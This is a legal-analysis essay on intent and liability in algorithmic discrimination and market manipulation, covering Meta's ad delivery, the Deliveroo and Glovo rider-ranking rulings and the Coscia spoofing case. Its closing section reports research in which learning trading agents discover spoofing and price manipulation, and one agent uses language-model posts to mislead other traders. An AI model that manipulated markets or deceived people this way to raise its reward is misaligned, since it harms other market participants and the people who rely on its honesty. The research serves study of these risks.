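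For race, Meta makes the same calculation with four groups, estimating each user's race from their surname and postcode. When the gap is too wide, the system raises or lowers the bid for particular users. In the earlier example, multiplying the bid for the woman by 1.3 would make the flat advert worth 0.195, and she would see it. The part of the system that changes the bids doesn't receive her sex or race. It uses a summary of her data and the latest measurement of the gap to predict which change will narrow the gap.

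In a January 2023 letter to the court, the Justice Department set out the targets. By the end of that year, 91.7% of housing adverts shown more than 1,000 times had to have a gap of 10% or less for sex, and 81% had to meet the same limit for race. An outside reviewer checked the figures every four months, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied.

Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by running the same adverts with and without it. With the system, the gap for race fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons. They had to estimate Meta's baseline from the corrected adverts, which probably makes the system look somewhat more effective than it is, but the improvement was large. The gap for sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons, so there was little to correct.

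Across all 36 comparisons, adverts reached about 10% fewer people with Meta's correction system on, and reaching each person cost about 12% more. With a hair-product advert that normally went mostly to Black women, the system sometimes reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared. Meta can still meet its target when this happens, because the target counts showings instead of people. As Imana and colleagues point out, Meta could show an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the measured gap would be zero.

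Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, as it had announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The protection seems weaker for these adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as housing, 43–44% of its showings went to Black users, compared with 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advert and 60–65% with no correction. They used only one advert for this test, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

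The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, and no extension had been reported by early December. Unless the parties extended it, Meta is no longer under court order to run the system, and the government's promise not to sue again over the same practices has lapsed. The Justice Department is abandoning disparate impact as a theory of liability, so the government would probably have to prove intent in a new suit.

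### *Liapes*: knowing use of a trait

Samantha Liapes, a woman over forty, sued Facebook, claiming that it had kept life insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. She relied on California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which generally requires proof of intentional discrimination. The trial court dismissed her claim at the pleading stage, but the California Court of Appeal revived it in September 2023.

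The court disagreed with Facebook's argument, reported by Legal Newsline, that its tools were neutral and helpful to consumers. It noted that Facebook required users to reveal their age and gender and urged advertisers to target by them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the court held that because Facebook could refuse an advert with age or gender restrictions, it "knowingly sends or publishes an ad that discriminates" when it runs one. The court also held that tools such as Lookalike Audience were "not facially neutral".

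Facebook allegedly knew more than the state did in *Feeney*, where the state knew only the effect of a neutral rule. If an insurer asks Facebook to show an advert to men under forty and Facebook does so, it knows that it is applying a rule about sex and age. It doesn't matter whether Facebook would have been equally willing to show the advert to everyone.

This reasoning is less convincing for delivery, where there may be no such rule. Liapes alleged that the delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender, and the court had to accept this as true. In a letter criticising the decision, the International Center for Law & Economics (2023) argued that with so many users and adverts, some correlation between delivery and protected traits is inevitable without any "purposeful exclusions". It said that treating correlations as evidence of intent would amount to strict liability. This is a fair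 objection to a claim based only on a skewed audience, but it does not answer an allegation that Facebook chose age and gender as inputs.

The law professor Goldman (2023) objected in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* that insurers routinely charge different prices by age and gender. An insurer may therefore have an ordinary reason to advertise different policies to different people. But this would be a better defence for showing Liapes a different life insurance advert than for showing her none.

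California's highest court declined to review the decision, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. The decision has been less useful against advertisers. In October 2025, in a case Goldman discusses in a later post, a California appeals court rejected a Facebook user's claim against Woodbury University. The user had alleged that Facebook's algorithm discriminated regardless of the audience an advertiser chose. The court held that this allegation was inconsistent with the claim that Woodbury helped Facebook discriminate. An advertiser that asked to reach everyone does not become responsible for a skew that Facebook introduced later.

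### *Equal Rights Center*: college adverts

In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, relying partly on the District's Human Rights Act. The complaint alleged that Meta steered adverts for for-profit colleges towards Black users, and that adverts for public colleges went disproportionately to white users. In July 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* let the case proceed in the D.C. Superior Court.

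According to a commentary from Brookings, a think tank, the order upheld claims of both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The order gives more support to that reading on disparate impact than on intent. Williams called the allegation that Meta denied Black users equal service for a discriminatory reason "archetypal". But when she addressed Meta's argument that the group had alleged neither intent nor an unjustified impact, she analysed only impact, finding that the group had identified a practice, a disparity and a causal link between them. She mentioned that Meta allegedly used the algorithm "knowingly", but she did not decide whether knowingly keeping it would make the discrimination intentional.

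*Liapes* treats the knowing use of a trait as intentional, while *Equal Rights Center* allows a claim over the effects of ad delivery without deciding what Meta intended.

Both courts also rejected Meta's defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. Williams reasoned that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, not from anything the colleges had written. This fits the facts well, since the same adverts would cause no such harm if Meta distributed them evenly. But deciding who sees which content is also a large part of publishing. A federal appeals court in New York took that view of Facebook's algorithms in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about terrorist content, so higher courts may disagree with Williams.

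Two European equality bodies also found against Meta in 2025, without having to establish intent. In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex. In October, France's Defender of Rights found that the delivery of these adverts amounted to indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Neither body can impose a fine, and Meta disputed the French finding. Both decisions concern Meta's responsibility for a skewed result, so they are poor evidence that Meta intended it.

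### Relevance as a reason

Meta's main explanation for its delivery system is that people prefer adverts that interest them and that advertisers get more for their money. This is probably true of most adverts. Corpus and Koenecke cite research showing that if men and women respond at different rates, equalising delivery between them makes the system less effective, even when its predictions are perfectly accurate.

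Housing and job adverts are a harder case, partly because the predictions depend on which adverts people have already seen. The government alleged that Facebook trained its software on clicks from the years when landlords could exclude Black users. People who never received a housing advert could not click on one, so the software would underestimate their interest and send them fewer adverts later. Facebook may honestly use such predictions to make adverts relevant, but the predictions can still be inaccurate.

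Relevance also has a different legal effect under each theory. If Meta expressly used race to predict interest, that use would be intentional even if the prediction was useful. If the software used only neutral data, relevance would be a legitimate reason for keeping it, but the plaintiffs could respond under disparate impact by showing that Meta had a less discriminatory alternative.

### Continuing after notice

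Facebook had plenty of warning about the first stage. According to the government, it approved housing adverts in October 2016 that excluded ethnic groups. It said the next month that it would disable the feature for housing, and in February 2017 it promised an automated check. It approved such adverts again in November 2017. In early 2018, after publicity about the same problem, it also approved adverts that excluded parents.

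The government called this "deliberate indifference", a standard American courts use in some discrimination cases. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a school could be liable for ignoring severe sexual harassment of one pupil by another. The standard fits Facebook's menus fairly well, because a landlord who excluded Black users had discriminated on purpose and Facebook allegedly tolerated it.

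The indifference theory fits the delivery system less well. The government also accused Facebook of indifference to the effects of its own algorithms, but there may be no deliberate discriminator at that stage for Facebook to tolerate. If so, Facebook only knew about a harmful side effect and kept the system that caused it. Under *Feeney*, that is acting "in spite of" the harm. In that case, Massachusetts had also kept its preference for veterans for years while knowing whom it excluded.

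Once a company has notice of a side effect, its reasons for continuing become the most useful evidence of purpose, because knowledge alone does not make the effect intended. Suppose an internal test in January shows that adverts for flats are going mostly to white users, and the company rejects a correction that an engineer offers in February. If records show that it refused because the correction would raise the cost of reaching each person by 12%, it put money ahead of fairness but did not try to exclude anyone. If the correction was free and worked just as well, a jury could reasonably suspect that the company wanted the skew. If a manager wrote that landlords liked the audience as it was, the company kept the system *because of* whom it excluded. Its purpose would be discriminatory even if its only motive was to please customers.

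Some evidence suggests that a cheaper correction exists. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advert's budget into separate campaigns for each group reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. But they published this in 2025, so it can't show what Facebook knew in 2018. The government alleged that Facebook knew by then that removing protected traits would not stop the skew. It did not describe any better option that Facebook had considered and rejected, or Facebook's reasons for doing so.

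Budget splitting is also a problem for any rule that treats every knowing use of a trait as wrongful. An advertiser who splits a budget by sex has to target men and women separately. Meta bars this for housing, job and credit adverts because landlords and employers could use the same controls to exclude people. A court would have to look at the budgets, and at why the advertiser set them, to tell budget splitting from exclusion.

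## Ranking delivery riders: Deliveroo in Bologna

Under *Feeney*, a company that knows its software harms a group, but keeps it for some other reason, has not discriminated on purpose. In Europe, the same company can still lose a discrimination case. On 31 December 2020, Judge Chiara Zompì of the Tribunale di Bologna, a trial court, ruled that Deliveroo had discriminated against its Italian riders through the program that ranked them, without finding that anyone at Deliveroo wanted to harm them. The three trade unions that brought the case did not name any rider who had lost work.

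### Early access to shifts

Every Monday, riders could book work sessions for the following week. The 15% with the best scores could open the booking calendar at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00, and everyone else at 17:00, when they could choose only from what was left. The ranking used two scores:

- **Reliability** fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, because the app checked their location.
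- **Participation** depended on how often a rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, when demand was highest.

(Some accounts, such as Social Europe's, say the ruling was about "Frank", Deliveroo's algorithm for assigning orders. Deliveroo told the court that Frank had nothing to do with the ranking.)

Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He said he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. Those figures are one man's experience, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice.

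Suppose Anna and Marco are both in the first group. Each books 20 sessions during the scoring period and misses the same four weekend evenings, Anna because she is on strike and Marco because he is at the beach. Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, but if reliability is the share of booked sessions that a rider attends, both riders fall from 100% to 80%. Their participation scores fall too. Prisco dropped from the second group to the third when his reliability went from 86% to 81%, so Anna and Marco could easily end up in the third group, with an hour or two of work. The same would happen if Anna had flu, but neither rider would have lost anything if Deliveroo's system had crashed on those evenings.

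Deliveroo said that a rider in Anna's position could protect her score by cancelling in advance, or by logging in and refusing every order. Zompì rejected both suggestions. Advance notice would let Deliveroo replace the strikers, which would defeat the strike. Logging in meant travelling to the delivery zone, which amounts to turning up for work and is impossible for someone ill in bed. Deliveroo also argued that booking was optional because riders could log in without a reservation. But this worked only if a session was still free, and Prisco said he had never found one.

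### The blindfold

Italian discrimination law follows EU directives, which distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It discriminates indirectly if it applies an apparently neutral rule that puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Italian statute protects "personal beliefs" as well as religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Italy's Court of Cassation had held earlier in 2020 that these beliefs include trade union activity.

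Deliveroo said, apparently as a defence, that its platform did not know why riders missed sessions and did not want to know. Zompì held that this ignorance was the source of the discrimination, because the program treated a rider with a legally protected reason for her absence the same as one with a trivial reason. In the example, Anna's strike and Marco's day at the beach counted equally.

Zompì's best evidence came from Deliveroo's own witness, Martino Madelli. He testified that the company considered a rider's reasons in two situations: an accident that prevented the rider from working consecutive shifts, and a system failure. Staff could then use a special program to simulate attendance or remove the missed session from the record. Deliveroo's internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. Zompì concluded that "when it wants, the platform can take off the blindfold", in Social Europe's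 translation, and that ignoring riders' reasons in every other case was a deliberate choice. *Counterfactual fairness*, a scholarly analysis of the ranking, also interprets the ruling as a finding about the system's design rather than its technical limits.

The two exceptions prove that Deliveroo could have excused strikers and sick riders and chose not to, but not that it did so to punish strikers. It may have excused system failures because they were its own fault and accidents because they were easy to verify, and ignored all other reasons to avoid checking thousands of doctors' notes. In the language of *Feeney*, it would then have acted "in spite of" the harm.

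The unions alleged that Deliveroo had introduced the ranking just as riders began to organise strikes in 2017 and 2018, which would suggest a discriminatory purpose. An American plaintiff alleging disparate treatment would have built the case around that timing and asked for the managers' emails from those months. Zompì made no finding about the timing and didn't need to, because under Italian case law an employer can discriminate without intending to.

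Deliveroo complained that "not a single case of objective and real discrimination" had emerged at trial (DPTribune's *Italian court rules against ‘discriminatory’ Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*). This is a fair description of the evidence, but the statute covers rules that *may* put a group at a disadvantage. The court hardly needed statistics for strikers, since a rider who strikes during a booked session misses it. The finding is weaker for parents and disabled riders because, although they probably miss more sessions than other riders, nobody showed how many more.

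### The cost of not explaining the algorithm

In an Italian discrimination case, the claimant must first present facts, such as statistics, from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate.

The unions said that cancelling less than 24 hours before a session could lower a rider's scores, and Deliveroo denied it. Zompì observed that Deliveroo had never explained how the program calculated the scores, and that it had the burden of doing so because it was the party with access to the evidence. But she did not treat its silence as proof. She relied on Deliveroo's website, which warned riders that late cancellation could lower their statistics, and on Madelli, who first denied any effect and then conceded that participation might suffer. Because Deliveroo had not explained the formula, it could not rebut the evidence that the unions already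 had.

Deliveroo also failed to justify the ranking. It argued that it could legitimately record missed sessions because riders were self-employed, but Zompì thought this assumed what Deliveroo had to prove. She ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the ruling. Deliveroo had already stopped using the ranking in November 2020.

EU case law also allows courts to count an employer's lack of transparency against it. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) discusses three decisions of the EU's Court of Justice that predate most of the debate about algorithms. In *Danfoss* (1989), the court held that if a pay system is opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Kelly* (2011), it held that a rejected applicant for a course had no automatic right to information about the other applicants. In *Meister*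 (2012), it added that a refusal to disclose any information can still count as evidence of discrimination.

Kelly-Lyth concludes that claimants don't need to know how an algorithm works. If they can show that it disadvantages their group and the employer can't explain it, a court could find that the employer has no justification. Showing the disadvantage is harder. The unions in Bologna were able to because Deliveroo described the penalties on its website. Workers who are given a secret score have less evidence to start with, and the applicants suing Workday have a similar problem because they can't see its privileged bias tests.

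### Glovo in Palermo

On 17 November 2023 Judge Fabio Montalto of the Tribunale di Palermo took the same approach to Foodinho, which runs the delivery service Glovo in Italy. Foodinho's "excellence score" also gave some riders earlier access to sessions. It rewarded those who had made many deliveries in the previous 28 days and who worked at dinner time on weekends and holidays, and penalised those who missed booked sessions.

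Foodinho did not know its riders' personal circumstances. Montalto held that a company can't make workers compete for sessions while deliberately ignoring circumstances that put some of them at a disadvantage. He found indirect discrimination against riders who were less able to compete because of age, disability or family duties, and against observant Jews, who could work fewer of the rewarded hours because of the Sabbath. He also found that the penalty for missed sessions discriminated against strikers, though it made up only 5% of the score. As in Bologna, the unions identified no victim, but Montalto required only that the rules have a concrete potential to cause harm. He awarded the unions €40,000 and ordered Foodinho to draw up a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination.

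Montalto rejected the unions' claim about facial recognition. Riders had to pass a face check at least once a day, and those who failed too many times could not book new sessions until Foodinho had investigated. Foodinho allowed eight failed attempts in Palermo and eighteen in L'Aquila. Montalto accepted the difference because riders in different cities do not compete with one another, and because Foodinho had based the limits on how often it found people illegally handing over their accounts. He also thought the check was a proportionate way to prevent the exploitation of workers.

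Foodinho gave a real operational reason only on the facial recognition claim, which was also the only claim it won. For the score, it said only that the rules were meant to protect riders. A platform might be able to keep part of its ranking if it proved that it could not otherwise find enough riders on Saturday nights. Both Italian decisions come from trial courts, and neither tested such a justification.

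### A swimming pool in Eastleigh

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) that direct discrimination does not require a motive, even though it means treating someone worse *because of* a characteristic.

The council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free in its pool. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so he had to pay and she did not. The Court of Appeal sided with the council because its reason was to help pensioners, not to favour women. The Lords reversed that decision by a majority. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, they made the defendant's intention, motive and purpose irrelevant, and asked only whether Mr James would have received the same treatment "but for" his sex. He would not have, because a woman of 61 paid nothing.

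The preference for veterans in *Feeney* helped far more men than women, but it did not depend on sex as the Eastleigh rule did. A woman in Massachusetts could be a veteran and many men were not, whereas in Eastleigh every woman of 61 qualified and no man of 61 did. An American court might well have agreed with the Lords, since the Supreme Court held in *Johnson Controls* that a good motive does not excuse an explicit rule about sex.

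EU and US law differ more over proxies. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that an employer who rejects a woman for being pregnant directly discriminates by sex, even if its only concern is the cost of her absence. The US Supreme Court had held in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976) that leaving pregnancy out of a disability plan was not sex discrimination, and Congress had to amend the statute to override that ruling.

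### Can a program discriminate directly?

Most European scholars have treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some of these algorithms discriminate directly. The distinction matters because an employer can almost never justify direct discrimination, however useful the program is.

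Kelly-Lyth describes two ways this can happen. In the first, the program uses a criterion that is inherently discriminatory, as pregnancy was in *Dekker*. If a clerk deducts five points from every applicant who attended a girls' school, the employer is liable whatever the clerk was thinking. Kelly-Lyth sees no reason why the employer should escape liability when a program deducts the points.

In the second, the program copies human bias. UK courts already treat a manager's subconscious preference for men as direct discrimination. If a program learns that preference from the manager's past decisions, the three scholars would call that direct discrimination too. This is the bolder claim, because the manager may have left years ago and perhaps nobody now at the company shares the bias.

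*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) turns the first route into a two-part test. A claimant would have to show that the program's inputs include a feature inextricably linked to the protected characteristic, and that the program used this feature to treat someone worse. For example, a photograph of a face reveals skin colour, but a program that analyses the photograph may not use it. An expert can often check whether the program uses a feature by changing it and seeing whether the result changes. The paper leaves out the second route because judges have decided cases about subconscious bias intuitively, without producing a test that anyone could apply to a machine. This is a serious gap, because copied bias is probably much more common in learning algorithms than a perfect proxy.

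Courts have also been strict about what counts as inextricably linked. UK law requires an "exact correspondence" between the proxy and the characteristic, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024). In *Jyske Finans*, a lender demanded extra proof of identity from an EU citizen born outside the EU, and the EU court held that country of birth was not inextricably linked to ethnic origin. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) warns that the court might treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination too. A learning algorithm can combine dozens of weak clues about a person's sex, none an exact match, and courts have not said whether an 80% or 90% overlap would be enough.

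A more basic objection follows from *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022), which argues that people discriminate directly when they treat someone badly and regard that person's protected characteristic as a reason to do so. A program does not regard anything as a reason in the ordinary sense, so a claimant would have to find a person who regarded the characteristic that way. This would bring back much of the inquiry into state of mind that European law seemed to have avoided. But the account is hard to reconcile with *James*, since nobody at the council needed to think that being a man was a reason to charge Mr James.

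Even supporters of the argument have trouble separating bias from merit. Kelly-Lyth imagines a program that favours applicants who speak slowly because slow speakers make more sales. If slow speakers sell more only because they tend to be men and clients prefer men, the program is largely predicting which applicants are men. An employer could honestly believe it was selecting for sales ability and still have no defence if a court called this direct discrimination.

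Scholars disagree about whether Deliveroo's discrimination was direct or indirect because the line between the two is blurred. Carinci's *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano* classifies the Bologna case as direct discrimination on union grounds, although Zompì expressly called it indirect. Zompì's label fits the facts better. Everyone whom an employer rejects for being pregnant is a woman, but the riders who lost points for missing a session included people who were ill or at the beach as well as strikers. If Deliveroo had deducted points only from riders who were on strike, Carinci would be right, and a business reason probably would not have saved the ranking.

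## Trading programs and market manipulation: United States v. Coscia

Judge Zompì ruled against Deliveroo without deciding why the company had designed its ranking as it did. American prosecutors who accuse a trader of spoofing must prove intent, because cancelling an order is a crime only if the trader intended to cancel it when placing it. In 2015 a jury in Chicago found that Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had that intent when his software placed and withdrew hundreds of thousands of orders. He was the first trader convicted under the spoofing ban of 2010, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). His case also went further than those against Cendyn, RealPage or Workday, because a jury weighed the evidence and convicted him.

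### One round of copper trading

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the orders waiting to trade. Each buy order gives the highest price the trader will pay, each sell order gives the lowest price the trader will accept, and a trade happens when the two prices meet. Everyone can see how many contracts others want to buy or sell at each price. If buyers want ten contracts at the best price and an order to buy another hundred appears, many traders will expect the price to rise and hurry to buy. An order can move the price even if nobody trades with it.

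Judge Ripple's opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), written for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes how Coscia exploited this for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of trading in copper futures, 32755 stood for a price of $3.2755 a pound:

1. Coscia's software placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price.
2. It then placed large orders to buy, first at 32740, then at 32745 and 32750. Other traders saw what looked like strong and rising demand.
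3. A buyer took the five contracts at 32755, and the software withdrew its large orders.
4. The software then did the reverse. It placed a small order to buy five contracts at 32750, along with large orders to sell 184 contracts in total, first at 32770 and then at 32765. This looked like a sudden glut.
5. The price fell, a seller supplied five contracts at 32750, and the software cancelled the large orders.

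The round took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so Coscia made $62.50. His software repeated the process tens of thousands of times in various markets, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

### What the cancellation rules showed

Coscia had commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "[l]ike a decoy", and that the large orders were meant to "pump [the] market". Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react.

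Park also explained that the software cancelled a large order after a set time (usually measured in milliseconds), as soon as another trader filled part of it, or once the small order on the other side had completely filled.

The time limit on the large orders proves little, since legitimate programs also cancel stale orders. The rule that cancelled large orders once they were partly filled is harder to explain. A trader who wants fifty contracts at a certain price is normally pleased to get the first five. A cautious trader might cancel the rest for fear that whoever took the five knows something, but that trader would have the same worry about small orders, which Coscia's software allowed to fill. The rule that cancelled the large orders once the small order filled is the most revealing of the three, because it meant that the large orders stayed in the market only until they had helped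 the small one to trade.

In a deposition, a regulator's lawyers asked Coscia why he had protected only the large orders from being filled. He replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said the reason was obviously to reduce risk. That is a sensible reason to avoid large trades, but it doesn't explain why he placed large orders at all. He also said he had watched the screen and noticed that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. This explanation hurt him more because it matched the prosecution's theory that the large orders were useful to him even if no one traded with them.

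### Why cancelling most orders is lawful

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. But a trader can cancel that many orders and still have been willing to trade on each one while it was open. Suppose a dealer offers to buy at $99 and sell at $101. Whenever the market moves by a few cents, she cancels both orders and posts new ones. If only two in a hundred of her orders are filled before she cancels them, she has cancelled 98%.

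The prosecution therefore needed better comparisons than a high cancellation rate. The opinion reports several:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

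The most useful comparison is between Coscia's large orders and his own small ones. He placed both in the same markets at nearly the same moments, so a general habit of caution would have affected both. Large orders may be harder to fill, but size alone is unlikely to explain why his small orders filled about 445 times as often in Chicago. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders usually place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia's average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade, while for other traders the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

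Ripple held that the intent requirement distinguishes spoofing from fill-or-kill and stop-loss orders. The exchange cancels a fill-or-kill order unless it can fill the whole order immediately, and a stop-loss order tells a broker to sell once the price reaches a certain level. Traders design both to be filled under certain conditions, but in Ripple's view Coscia never intended to trade on his large orders. The law firm Davis Polk considered this useful guidance in *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, because critics had worried that the ban's wording could cover many legitimate orders.

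The distinction is less clear than Ripple made it sound. Coscia's software also cancelled orders when certain conditions were met, and other traders did fill a few of his large orders. Almost any order can be described either as one to trade if something happens or as one to cancel if it doesn't. The difference is in what the trader would count as success. An honest dealer wants the order filled, whereas Coscia regarded even the few fills of his large orders as malfunctions, and his software contained a rule to limit the damage.

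Coscia also couldn't claim to have changed his mind after placing an order, because his software already contained the rules for canceling it. The appeals court asked only whether a rational jury could have found the intent beyond reasonable doubt, and concluded that one easily could. It upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year prison sentence.

### The programmer: Jitesh Thakkar

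Coscia asked for the decoys and profited from them, so the design was evidence of his own purpose. Park understood what the large orders were for and wrote the code anyway, but he was a witness, not a defendant. The Justice Department later prosecuted a different programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, on one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to FinanceFeeds' *Jury fails to reach unanimous verdict in spoofing case targeting software developer*. Thakkar's company had built software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it to spoof the market for futures on the S&P 500 share index.

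One function in the software kept an order at the back of the queue by slightly changing its size whenever another trader joined. Exchanges usually fill orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived, so the one at the back is least likely to trade. Most traders want to be at the front, so the function was good evidence of what Sarao wanted from his orders, but the jury had to decide what Thakkar wanted. His defence was that the program had legitimate uses, such as creating "fill and kill" orders on exchanges that did not offer them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*.

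The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because the government had no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao. The remaining charges were for aiding and abetting, which requires an intent to help another person commit the crime. The judge had refused to tell the jurors that they could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. That instruction might have helped the government, which had more evidence that Thakkar should have suspected something than that he shared Sarao's aim. The jury split 10–2 in favour of acquittal, and the government dropped the case in April 2019 (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019).

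A developer earns the same fee whether or not the customer spoofs, so the feature alone is weak evidence of a shared purpose. The case would have been much stronger if the developer had shared in Sarao's profits or if Sarao had asked for a decoy in a message. The hotel cases had the opposite problem, because the vendor's aims were clearer than its customers'.

### Athena: buying at the last moment

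In October 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, found that Athena Capital Research, a small New York trading firm, had manipulated the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq shares between June and December 2009. SEC (2014) called this the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm. Athena's method did not require cancelling orders.

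Nasdaq sets each stock's closing price in an auction at the end of the day. Suppose buy orders for the close exceed sell orders by 10,000 shares. Athena offers to sell those 10,000 shares in the auction, so it must first buy them. It buys them all in the last two seconds before the auction, pushing the price from $20.00 to $20.06 and paying $20.03 on average. If the auction then sets the closing price at $20.06, Athena makes $300.

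Part of this trading is ordinary, since a firm that has promised to sell 10,000 shares at the close has good reason to buy 10,000 first. But a firm that only wanted to cover its promise would try not to push up the price it paid. Athena's late trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected shares in the seconds before the close.

The SEC relied on Athena's internal emails to explain why the firm traded this way. According to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a manager noticed that the algorithm, which the firm called Gravy, had once bought only about a quarter of its target and had not moved the price. He told colleagues to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". That could be a worry about having too few shares to sell, but it is harder to read innocently alongside the phrase "owning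 the game", which the SEC treated as a reference to the algorithm's effect on prices. After Nasdaq sent an automated warning about attempts to manipulate closing prices, Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it to two managers with the message, "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose", and the firm kept trading.

Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested this reading of the emails.

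### Programs that discover manipulation

Park could explain Coscia's cancellation rules because he had written them. If a trading algorithm learns that decoy orders are profitable, there may be no such rule and no conversation about decoys. Several researchers have tested whether algorithms can learn this.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes a simulated market with 900 traders, who each weighed a share's underlying value against the recent trend in its price, with some random variation. Mizuta added one more trader and searched for its most profitable trading plan with a genetic algorithm, which copies and randomly alters the most successful plans. Each plan was a list of 800 choices to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm tried 10,000 plans in each of 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulations.

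The winning plan bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. The simulated traders that followed trends then kept buying, and the plan sold its shares to them at the higher price. Mizuta had not suggested this strategy. When he repeated the search with fixed prices that the trader's orders could not affect, the winning plan bought shares while they were cheap.

The contrast matters because firms often test trading programs on historical prices, which don't respond to the program's orders, so the program can't learn that it can move the market. But a firm can have an honest reason to train a program in a simulation that does respond. A fund that needs to sell a million shares, for example, wants to avoid driving down the price it gets. Choosing such a simulation is therefore weak evidence of purpose. Mizuta also ran the whole experiment only once, against simulated traders who behaved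 identically each time unless the added trader affected them. The experiment shows that a program can find manipulation, but not how often programs would.

Trading programs can also learn to spoof without being given spoofing as an option. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), an early study, included spoofing among its program's possible actions and examined when it would be profitable. David Byrd did not give his program that option. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), he recalls his 2022 finding that a learning trader can discover spoofing when other traders respond to the order book. According to *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), that trader's task was to maximise profit, and it needed only the ability to place and cancel orders.

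In a 2025 experiment, Byrd gave a learning trader a second way to influence others, through social media posts. The trader operated in a simulation based on real Nasdaq orders, where it chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative to be about the stock. A language model wrote posts expressing that sentiment, and another simulated trader read them and traded on them. The learning trader's reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and it learned to slant its posts to increase that reward. An owner who connects a trading program to a social media account gives it an obvious opportunity to mislead people, so making that connection would be better evidence of recklessness than only instructing the program to make money.

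Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, asked how well a program can find ways to manipulate prices in a noisy market. The program had to start and finish with no shares, so it could profit only from the way its own trades moved the price. This was possible because large orders moved the price less per share than small ones did. Under the price-impact curve they used, an order ten times as large moved the price only 1.26 times as far. If buying one share raises the price by one cent, buying ten shares one at a time raises it by ten cents, at an average cost of 5.5 cents above the starting price. Selling all ten at once then lowers the price by only about 1.3 cents, so the program can sell at about 8.7 cents above the starting price and make a profit before other trading costs.

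When prices fluctuated moderately, the learning program found profitable strategies without knowing this curve. It did better than a conventional method that had the correct formula but had to estimate its values from the same amount of data. When prices fluctuated a lot, neither worked. The researchers use "price manipulation" as a technical term for any round trip that makes an expected profit by moving prices. The definition doesn't require deception or intent, so a program could meet it without anyone breaking American law.

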